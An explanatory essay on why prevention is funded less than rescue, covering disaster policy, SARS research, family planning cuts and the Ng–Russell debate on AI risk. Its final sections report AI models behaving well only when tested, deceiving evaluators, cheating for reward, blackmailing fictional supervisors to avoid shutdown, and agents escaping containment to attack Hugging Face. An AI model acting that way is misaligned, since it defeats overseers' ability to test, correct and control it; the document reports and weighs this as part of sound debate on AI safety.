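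Suppose farmers' pumps can reach water 60 metres down, and the water is now at 40 metres and falling by half a metre a year. It will be out of reach in 40 years. If new crops take 20 years to breed and distribute, the funder has 20 years to decide. But if pumping could plausibly speed up, so that the water fell by 0.8 metres a year, it would be out of reach in 25 years and the funder would have only five years to decide. The funder should plan for the earlier deadline, and could start a small breeding trial now to find out whether 20 years is realistic.

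The plan also needs a stopping rule, which the funder should publish before spending any money. The funder would stop paying for efforts to reduce births in any country where the total fertility rate has stayed below 2.5 for five years. The threshold is above replacement because fertility has usually kept falling after reaching that level, and China's experience shows the danger of waiting too long to stop. Clinics and schools in those countries could still receive money for the benefits to patients and pupils.

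A programme can also fail while overpopulation remains a danger. If a five-year randomised trial rules out a reduction in births of more than 5 per cent, the funder should stop crediting the programme with slowing population growth. If there is evidence of coercion, such as staff quotas or a clinic refusing to remove an implant, the funder should stop funding the programme without waiting for the next review.

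People whose salaries depend on a programme should not decide whether it has met the conditions for stopping. Each grant could have a fixed end date, so that it ends unless it is renewed. The funder should keep paying for censuses and fertility surveys after everything else has ended, because birth rates might rise again and these would be the first to show it.

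## Why prevention is harder to fund than rescue

A staged plan works only if someone keeps paying for it through years when nothing seems to be going wrong, and governments are not good at this. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them, or about six cents for every dollar of relief.

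### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009), who compiled those figures, asked whether voters were part of the reason. For almost every US county, they gathered the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, the damage from natural disasters, and federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief was mostly payments to people who had lost things such as crops or homes. Preparedness included flood defences, training for firefighters and plans for earthquakes. They compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican could not distort the result.

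Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending made no detectable difference. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share rose by about 0.8 percentage points. Across the country, roughly $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote.

Preparedness saved far more money than was spent on it. When a county's preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was 1 per cent higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105 per cent lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million. One per cent of preparedness spending over two cycles was $6.7 million, so each dollar avoided $7.37 of damage. Flood walls keep working after that, but they wear out, and later savings count for less. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear a year, which shrinks the savings by a factor of about 1.47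 from each cycle to the next. On those assumptions, the savings total about $15 per dollar spent.

The $15 figure is rough. The margin of error alone runs from about $3 to $27. It is also an average, and the next dollar would probably achieve less, because governments tend to build the most urgent defences first. But even $3 would be a good return, and voters gave presidents no reason to pursue it.

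Healy and Malhotra's data don't support a simple explanation based on short-sightedness. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Projects that a president started and finished within one term won no more votes than longer ones, and large projects won no more than small ones. Who received the money mattered much more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on public needs such as clearing debris won none. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness grants paid to them directly, such as money to strengthen their roofs.

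Voters may have good reason to reward disaster relief more than prevention. Someone whose house has flooded can see whether help came, but few people can judge whether a levee is sound, so relief may be the best evidence they have of a government's competence.

A disaster can make people care about prevention for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put levees, pumps and flood walls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. (The later survey counted one priority instead of two, which exaggerates the fall.)

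Governments may be able to make preparation popular, though the evidence is slight. In the late 1990s the US federal disaster agency gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to plan defences with local businesses and residents. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage it had reportedly helped to limit.

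### People who never learn they were saved

If a flood wall saves 200 lives over a century, nobody knows who the 200 are, including the people saved. A helicopter crew that lifts 20 people off their roofs will be on the evening news. The beneficiaries of population work are even less visible, because most of them have not been born.

Terms of office are also short compared with the time prevention takes. A new Thames Barrier would take 30 years from decision to completion, or at least six British parliaments, so the minister who funds it is unlikely to be in office when it opens. Longer terms might not help much, though, if voters ignore even the projects that a government completes within its term.

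When the benefits of prevention cross borders, each country has a reason to let others pay. Suppose a vaccine programme costs $1 billion and would save the world $10 billion. A country that receives 5 per cent of the benefit gains $500 million, so it would lose $500 million by paying for the programme alone. In practice, a few rich governments pay anyway. In *Beyond Coronaviruses*, the vaccine scientist Hotez (2020) told a committee of Congress that the United States, Britain and the European Union provided 86 per cent of public funding for global health innovation. If one of them stops, few others could take over.

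Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that the programs would mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the danger had been invented.

The millennium bug made a hospital computer in Sheffield get mothers' ages wrong, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome. But countries and small firms that had done little to prepare also had few problems, which suggests that some of the repairs were unnecessary, although some of these countries and firms were using software that others had paid to correct. A company could find out what its repairs had prevented by running an unrepaired copy of its payroll software with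 the clock set forward. Hardly any other kind of prevention can be tested so cheaply, so a funder usually has to set up a comparison before the work starts, as the researchers in Matlab, Bangladesh, did.

### Coronavirus research between two outbreaks

SARS, a coronavirus disease, spread from southern China in 2002–03, infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800. Scientists published 716 papers on it in 2004, and the annual number then fell for fifteen years, according to *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies*. Two vaccines reached early safety trials in people. Developers dropped most of the work when the virus did not return, according to *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*.

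Hotez's team in Texas started work on a SARS vaccine about 2011 and had it ready for human trials in 2016. Texas Monthly's *Inside the Frantic and Frustrating Race to Develop a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that investors and grant-makers had by then moved on to Ebola, Zika and MERS, another coronavirus disease. "No one wants to invest in a product designed NOT to be used," Hotez told Congress. In 2017 and 2018 the World Health Organization listed SARS and MERS as research priorities, but *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* found that research on them did not grow relative to research on other diseases.

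Hotez claimed that a few million dollars for trials and a stockpile might have saved between $10 billion and $100 billion, a return of at least 10,000 to one. This estimate is too generous, since even on his own figures the lower return is in the low thousands, and he was seeking money for the vaccine at the time. Nobody knew whether a SARS vaccine would work against the new virus, and researchers cannot test whether a vaccine prevents a disease that nobody is catching. Even so, if trials costing $5 million had a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving $10 billion, the expected return would be 20 to one.

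Some of the earlier research helped in developing Covid-19 vaccines. The leading mRNA vaccines used a method of stabilising the virus's spike protein that scientists had developed while studying MERS. Laboratory research of this kind is easier to continue without an outbreak than a clinical trial is. Of the $105 billion that G20 countries spent on infectious disease research between 2000 and 2017, 58 per cent went to pre-clinical work and only 9 per cent to clinical trials, according to *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries*.

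Funding for hospitals' epidemic readiness also fell between outbreaks. Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020) found in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* that the budget of the Hospital Preparedness Program, the only federal fund for preparing the health system, fell consistently from 2003 to 2018. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, increased its spending on prevention over much of that period.

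Funding returned in 2020, when the US government alone committed more than $10 billion to Covid-19 vaccines. In May 2022 it awarded about $577 million to nine centres to develop antiviral drugs for Covid-19 and later pandemics, as *A high-throughput response to the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* records. In March 2025 the NIH ended the centres' funding on the grounds that the pandemic was over. That August the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The administration also asked Congress, in its 2026 budget proposal, to end the Hospital Preparedness Program.

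Fading interest only partly explains the latest cuts. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had long distrusted vaccines and said the mRNA ones did not protect people well enough. But the argument against the antiviral centres was that the outbreak was over, which had also ended most SARS research. Because the centres were also supposed to prepare for the next virus, that argument was weaker than it would be for a treatment meant only for the last one.

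### Why asteroid detection kept its money

Asteroid detection has had more stable support, although no large asteroid has hit a city in recorded history. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks as big as the Earth. Four years later NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide that come near the Earth, and it met that goal a couple of years late. Its yearly budget for the work has since grown from a few million dollars to well over $100 million, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to show that it could change the asteroid's path.

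Asteroid hunters have several advantages over population planners. They can count the asteroids they have found and estimate how many are left, so Congress can see progress even when nothing hits the Earth. Astronomers also want the telescopes for other research. One country can do most of the work without asking anyone to change how they live, and the work faces little political opposition.

Asteroid trackers also handle false alarms well. In February 2025 they put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent. Within weeks, better observations had reduced it to almost zero. Because they had published the odds throughout, the change looked like a refined estimate rather than a failed prediction.

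Asteroid work has kept its funding even though it is not the best use of the money. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on preventing pandemics saves several hundred times as many future lives as $100 spent on asteroid work. Support for asteroid work also has limits. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half by then.

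### The case for helping present victims first

Some of the reasons for putting rescue first are good ones. A woman dying in childbirth this year has a claim on anyone who could save her. The possible victims of a famine in 2080 may never exist, or may be richer than we are and able to look after themselves. Some philosophers also compare what each person stands to lose instead of adding up the losses. On this view, a trapped miner who faces almost certain death has a stronger claim to help than any one of a million people whose risk of death a safety measure would lower by one in 100,000.

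The obvious reply is that about ten of the million will die without the measure, and each of them will lose as much as the miner would. Not knowing their names doesn't make their deaths less bad. I find this convincing when the risk is well measured, as it is for road accidents, but less so when the figure of ten comes from a forecast that could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

We also know much more about what present victims need, because they can tell us. A trial of free contraceptives in Burkina Faso produced its result after three years. Someone who funds a programme to prevent hunger in 2080 will be dead before anyone can run the equivalent test. In the meantime, auditors can check whether the staff turned up and spent the money properly, but not whether they prevented anything. Chinese officials could claim 400 million averted births for decades because nobody could count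 births that had not happened. Funding also tends to attract people who are good at describing dangers when nobody can check its results.

Even the neglect of SARS looks more reasonable without hindsight. The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people, while SARS had killed nobody for a decade. HIV, which received 40 per cent of the G20's research money, has killed tens of millions. A grant-maker who moved from SARS to either disease was following the evidence. The mistake was not providing the few million dollars that a nearly finished SARS vaccine needed, which would barely have reduced the other budgets.

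These arguments apply more strongly to overpopulation than to dangers that leave nobody to rescue, such as human extinction, because later generations could still relieve most of the harm from overpopulation. They also support funding preventive work whose results someone can check within a few years.

### Whether prevention saves money

Politicians often promise that prevention will pay for itself. *Does Preventive Care Save Money?* (Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein, 2008), written during the 2008 US presidential campaign, compared that promise with the research on health care. Some preventive measures saved money, but the vast majority did not. The economist Joseph Newhouse later estimated that about 20 per cent of preventive measures both improve health and save money, according to Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Preventive Health Care* (2021).

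Prevention is harder to fund than rescue because it has to reach many people who would never have fallen ill. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people at $100 each, and two of them would otherwise have had an illness that costs $30,000 to treat. The clinic spends $100,000 to save $60,000. If ten of the people screened would have fallen ill, it would save $300,000 for the same $100,000. Cohen and colleagues report that screening all 65-year-olds for diabetes, instead of only those with high blood pressure, costs about $590,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Other measures, such as flu vaccination and advice on giving up smoking, are cheap or save money.

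A preventive measure can be worth funding even if it doesn't save money. In the imaginary clinic, two people avoid a serious illness for a net cost of $20,000 each, which many health services would pay. Heart surgery isn't expected to save money either. It is more useful to compare how much health each dollar buys, and by that standard prevention as a whole does no better than treatment. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reproduces a chart based on 599 studies, in which both prevention and treatment range from excellent to very poor value.

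This is consistent with the $15 from flood defences, because a levee protects everyone behind it at once and engineers know roughly where rivers flood. The $15 shouldn't be applied to population programmes, which are more like screening everybody because they have to reach millions of families to avert a danger that may affect few of them.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who have to choose between causes often compare them by scale, tractability and neglectedness. The method is common among charities and donors who try to do as much good as possible with each dollar. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents, which depends on how much others already spend. Multiplying the three gives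 the good done by an extra dollar:

good per dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ dollars added)

Neglectedness matters because extra money does less good as a problem's funding grows. Suppose solving a large problem would do 1,000 units of good and solving a smaller one would do 300. The large problem already receives $100 million a year, and the smaller one receives $5 million. For both, each doubling of the budget solves another 10 per cent of the problem. An extra $1 million raises the large problem's budget by 1 per cent and does 1.4 units of good. It raises the smaller one's budget by 20 per cent and does 7.9 units.

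| Yearly budget of the smaller problem | Good done there by the next $1 million | Good done by $1 million on the large problem |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| $10 million | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| $20 million | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| $30 million | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The smaller problem has lost its advantage by the time it receives $30 million, so a cause that deserves more money this year may not deserve it once others have funded it.

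The assumption of diminishing returns fails for work that is useless until it is finished, such as a levee. Years of work had already gone into the SARS vaccine, and the next few million dollars might have been worth more than everything before them. A cause can also be neglected because informed people have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. A small budget is therefore a better argument for funding AI safety research or crop breeding if someone can also name the projects that more money would pay for.

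### Family planning after the American cuts

Family planning has recently become much more neglected. Governments gave $1.58 billion in aid for it in 2019, the most since tracking began in 2012, and $1.36 billion in 2024 (Wexler, Kates and Lief, 2025, *Donor Government Funding for Family Planning in 2024*). In 2025 the total fell by 43 per cent, to $775 million. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, attributes almost all of the fall to the United States in *Donor Government Funding for Family Planning in 2025*.

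| Donor | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 580 | 24 |
| Netherlands | 195 | 177 |
| United Kingdom | 190 | 175 |
| Sweden | 116 | 113 |
| Canada | 102 | 100 |
| All donor governments | 1,360 | 775 |

President Trump froze foreign aid when he returned to office in January 2025. His administration then dissolved USAID, the agency that ran most American aid, and cancelled money that Congress had already approved. It specifically excluded family planning from the exemptions for life-saving work. Congress approved another $607.5 million for 2026, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025). But the administration plans to redirect or withhold nearly all of that year's money, according to a CNN report cited in UA.News' *Global funding for family planning falls by record 43%*. KFF says it is unclear whether the new Democratic majority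 in Congress can make the administration spend the money.

American politicians have fought over this aid for decades, mainly because of abortion, and some of the rules change whenever the presidency changes party. The cuts were not a response to a change in population forecasts. The United States was paying 43 per cent of the bill, and the women who lost services live abroad and cannot vote in American elections.

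The losses are serious, but their size is uncertain. *The Future of Family Planning Data* (Gates Institute, 2025) cites an estimate by the Guttmacher Institute, an American research group that supports reproductive rights, that a year of US funding provided contraception to 47 million women and couples and prevented 34,000 maternal deaths. The US government's estimate for 2023 was up to 24 million women and couples and 14,000 deaths. With funding of roughly $600 million a year, each maternal death prevented cost about $18,000 by Guttmacher's estimate and $43,000 by the government's. Both figures are well above the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life with bed nets, although contraception also does a lot for women who would not have died in childbirth.

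Guttmacher also estimated that the money prevented 7.6 million unplanned births a year, or nearly 6 per cent of all births in the world. The trial in Burkina Faso is a reason to doubt that estimate. But the vouchers there only lowered prices, while the American cuts have also caused contraceptives to run out, so the cuts may affect births more than the vouchers did. If Guttmacher is roughly right, surveys over the next few years should find a clear rise in births in the countries that lost the most aid. Some of these will be births that women had wanted later, so the effect on the eventual size of the population would be smaller.

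Early reports show disruption but don't yet measure births. Of the 108 World Health Organization country offices that answered a 2025 survey, more than four in ten reported moderate or severe disruption to family planning. Contraceptives that the US government had already bought expired while officials considered burning them. *Global Funding Crisis Deepens* (2026), from PMNCH, an international alliance for maternal and child health, reports that 69 per cent of the partner organisations surveyed in 67 countries had shrunk, suspended or closed programmes. These organisations depend on aid and have a reason to stress the damage, but closures are easy to verify. Total aid for reproductive health is projected to fall by 54 per cent between 2024 and 2026.

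With the diminishing returns in the example, an extra dollar of aid should now do about 1.75 times as much good as in 2024 (1,360 divided by 775), but only where donors had paid for everything. Where they paid for a tenth of family planning and cut their funding by 43 per cent, total spending fell by about 4 per cent, so an extra dollar does only slightly more good than before. New money is therefore best spent in countries that relied heavily on American aid and still have nurses to fit the implants. Once the nurses have left, a shipment of contraceptives achieves much less, however neglected the country has become.

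Family planning serves women who are alive now, and a clinic can report within a year how many it served and how many it turned away. In practice it has most of the advantages of rescue, and its supporters would probably raise more money by presenting it as rescue than by warning about the population in 2080.

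## Artificial intelligence and the comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Unlike family planning, research on the dangers of future AI does little for people who need help today, and Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in AI, argued that it was too early for such work. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and by March 2015 he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He told an interviewer that he wasn't trying to keep AI from turning evil, just as he did nothing about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". People may colonise Mars in a few hundred years, he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and the colony may then be crowded and polluted, but nobody can usefully work on that yet.

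Ng repeated the comparison for at least two years, giving different reasons. In 2015 he said that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that he didn't know how to work on it productively. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that at a conference in March 2016 he accepted that killer robots might be a real worry some day and didn't object to committees studying them, as long as he didn't have to sit on one. He was more dismissive in a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, where he saw no realistic path to such a threat and complained that policymakers were spending resources on "a phantom". A version quoted in *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) ends with "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

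Together, these remarks make an argument:

1. AI that could threaten humanity is a long way off.
2. Nobody knows what form it will take.
3. Work on making it safe would therefore be wasted if done now.
4. Worrying about it takes attention and money from harms that AI is already causing.

Someone who accepts every step of the comparison with overpopulation on Mars should fund something else. But a distant problem may not leave plenty of time if the solution takes a long time to develop. And if there is no realistic path to disaster, the other steps hardly matter.

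### Ng's later views

By the end of 2023 Ng was relying less on distance. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum that December, he said he could see no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction, and that most arguments for the danger came down to "it could happen". He then estimated the risk over the next hundred years by multiplying three probabilities:

- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: 1 in 1,000.
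- Other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it: 1 in 100.
- It gains the means to kill everyone: 1 in 100.

The product is one in 10 million. That implies about 830 expected deaths in a century among people now alive, and almost any road safety scheme would be a better use of money.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. The method is sound if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. On that basis, the 1 in 100 for the other systems looks too low, because if a flaw in a common training method turned one system against people, others trained in the same way might share it. Probabilities of 5, 30 and 10 per cent for the three steps would give 0.15 per cent, which is 15,000 times Ng's answer and amounts to about 12 million expected deaths. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit,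 says the median view in one survey of AI researchers was a chance of about 10 per cent, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Ng would reply that people overestimate the probability of unlikely disasters once they have pictured them, and that averaging opinions doesn't correct this.

He also asked Congress to fund government agencies to work out how AI might cause a catastrophe and how likely each route was. He was recommending early work on a danger he considered remote, so his practical advice had moved somewhat away from the Mars comparison.

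In September 2026 Ng called warnings of extinction from AI "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). A month later he compared AI to aviation (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*). Nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, but engineers have made flying safe by finding faults and fixing them, and he thinks AI is now in the middle of that process. This is a better comparison than Mars because it concerns machines that exist. But it assumes that after every failure someone will be left to investigate.

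Ng also says that companies spread fear to attract publicity and investors, and to persuade governments to block free competing models. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, answered an earlier version of this charge by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Some companies have the motives Ng describes, but those motives are little evidence of whether the danger is real. Ng has spent his career building and teaching AI, which is likewise no reason to reject his arguments.

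His views on present harms have changed more than his views on extinction. In 2017 he said that hype about evil robots was hiding a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs (Lynch, 2017). In May 2026 he wrote in *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (The Batch, 2026) that fears of mass unemployment were also overblown. He compared them with the "population bomb" fears of the 1960s, which led countries to adopt harsh policies. He is right about that history, but the harm came from compulsory limits on births. The equivalent mistake with AI would be an oppressive or very costly restriction, not a grant to study how AI systems fail.

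### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published the best-known reply in 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he argues that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation will take as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work.

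The asteroid analogy is a reply to the objection that the danger is far off, but not to the objection that its form is unknown. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size, path and date of impact, so engineers would know what they had to deflect, whereas nobody in 2015 had comparable information about AI.

Russell's other objection is stronger. Ng's comparison sounds convincing because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. Russell thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

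The two versions of the Mars story differ in how quickly the trouble begins. In Ng's, the colony would take generations to become overcrowded, and the colonists could see it coming and respond. In Russell's, they have no air and would die on the first day. Ng's version is more accurate if AI becomes dangerous gradually, through mistakes that people survive and correct, while Russell's is more accurate if AI becomes dangerous as soon as a system is capable enough to resist correction. Deciding between them would take evidence about how AI becomes dangerous, which the analogies don't provide.

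Ng sometimes tied the danger to sentience. In a version quoted in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), he stressed the difference between sentience and intelligence and saw no realistic way for AI to become sentient and turn evil. Russell's argument doesn't depend on sentience. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it feels no fear of death, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

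### Distance and lead time

In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion of the 2015 interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one participant separated how soon the danger might come from whether anyone could usefully work on it. The participant summarised MIRI's position as "uncertainty means we should not be confident we have all the time we need". This claim is much weaker than saying that dangerous AI is close, but it is enough to answer the argument that the danger is too distant to worry about.

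Suppose someone in 2015 thought dangerous AI had a 90 per cent chance of being a hundred years away and a 10 per cent chance of being fifteen years away, an average of about 92 years. If preparation takes fifteen years, waiting does no harm in the first case but leaves everyone unprepared in the second. The 10 per cent chance therefore matters far more than the average in deciding when to start.

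Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years also looks less reliable than it did. In 2015 he supported it by noting that translation programs had read more text than any person could and still translated far worse than people. Eight years later he told senators that AI could tutor students, help with writing and detect disease. Nobody should have relied on such a long forecast when the field could change so much in eight years, though this doesn't prove that AI capable of threatening humanity is near.

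### Whether anyone could know what to work on

Ng's better point is that researchers can't solve a problem whose form they don't know. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander sees some merit in this but replies that researchers can often produce a small, harmless version of a later problem and experiment on that. He cites a program that learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the test and misbehaved again afterwards. This was a laboratory curiosity at the time, but TVW now reports that some leading models have tried to deceive their evaluators in simulations.

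*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, also got a good deal right. It described a cleaning robot that earned a reward when it saw no mess, and so might disable its own vision, years before anyone had built the systems in which this kind of failure now matters. Christiano now says that companies' training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, according to an introduction to his November lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

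It is harder to predict how a far more capable system would do serious damage. The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains that the scenarios tend to be vague because a route to disaster that people can already describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats vagueness as proof that the danger is imaginary, but it doesn't make the danger more likely, and a funder can't do much with a warning about an unspecified failure.

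### What became of the early research

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the most successful piece of early safety research in June 2017, just over two years after Ng's interview. They wanted to train machines to pursue goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Their method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, works as follows:

1. A person watches two short clips of the machine's attempts at a task and picks the better one.
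2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each attempt a score that predicts such choices.
3. The machine practises until its attempts score highly.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with a simple formula:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. If the gap is three points, it predicts 95 per cent. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, without anyone having to define a backflip.

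OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. The introduction to Christiano's lectures calls the method a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. Other early projects had less success.

| Early work | Aim | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback (2017) | teach goals that nobody can write down | a standard part of training chatbots |
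| Interpretability (from about 2015) | work out what a neural network has learned by examining its insides | useful in some safety tests, but far from complete |
| Off-switch designs (2016) | build machines that don't resist being switched off | little direct use, though the problem has appeared in tests |
| Theories of ideal reasoners (mostly 2014–2020) | prove mathematically that a machine would behave safely | almost no use in training today's models |

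MIRI did much of the work on ideal reasoners. Its theories mostly concerned machines with clearly defined goals and beliefs. Companies instead built networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, and nobody can locate the goals in such a network. In 2020 MIRI announced that a newer research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed. It has since focused mostly on policy and public warnings.

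The off-switch research is harder to judge. Its designs have had little effect on chatbots, but TVW mentions simulations in which models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. The researchers picked a real problem, but they studied it in a kind of machine that companies didn't go on to build.

Ng was wrong that nobody could work productively on the problem, but partly right about why it was difficult. Human feedback and interpretability did well because researchers could test the methods on the small networks they already had, and the methods still worked on larger ones. Proofs about hypothetical machines lost most of their value when companies built something else. A funder facing another technology of unknown form should therefore favour work that researchers can test on present systems within a year or two, and put a smaller share into theory.

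Someone would probably have developed training with human feedback anyway once companies wanted to sell chatbots, and researchers had tried simpler versions before 2017. If so, the early work made the method available a few years sooner. It also had a downside, because a method that makes AI easier to direct makes it easier to sell, and ChatGPT set off a commercial race. Christiano has argued that the research did more good than harm, but he doesn't think it solved the problem. According to the introduction to his lectures, models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

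The early research was cheap compared with most of what governments and large charities fund. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, which later shared about $7 million among 37 projects. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to start Russell's research centre in 2016, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stuart Russell*. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million. These gifts total about a thirtieth of what donor governments spent on family planning in 2024.

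Much more money may soon be available for this work. The philosopher William MacAskill expects the stock market flotation of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei runs, to release a great deal of charitable money over the next year. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, nescio13 (2026) quotes him and complains that his interviewer never asked whether the same donor movement had helped to bring the danger closer. OpenAI's grant makes that a reasonable question. Funders who support the builders of a technology in order to make it safer should ask what else the money will pay for.

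### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that warnings of an AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe. Others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. All then rated how much various risks worried them.

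The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one kind of AI risk at a time. They are weaker evidence against Ng's claim to the Senate that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI and may spend it on the wrong problem. Survey respondents can worry about two risks without giving anything up, but committee time and regulatory budgets spent on one risk aren't available for the other. The experiments also didn't test Ng's claim that fear of contributing to extinction was keeping students out of AI.

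European lawmakers have addressed both present harms and future risks from AI. Constantin points out that a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act covers disinformation, major accidents and loss of human control. Many safety measures also help with both. For example, a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its testers is useful whether the model is hiding a plan or a fault in its medical advice.

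### The position in late 2026

AI systems have now taken harmful actions that nobody authorised. TVW describes tests in which leading models escaped the computers meant to contain them and broke into the systems of real companies. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, when they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Employees of AI companies signed a letter that month about pacing development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it "very important", according to *AI #179 Part 2*. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training over the summer, and the Associated Press reported a further pause in September. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked AI companies, including his own, to slow down, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down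 AI research* (2026).

The warnings have continued since October. Christiano said in his lectures that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even. He thinks they should probably slow down now. Meta's chief AI officer has warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that a member of Congress demanded a pause in response. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks also called for a pause in Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026), and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The US government relies on a voluntary arrangement under which developers let intelligence agencies examine new models before release.

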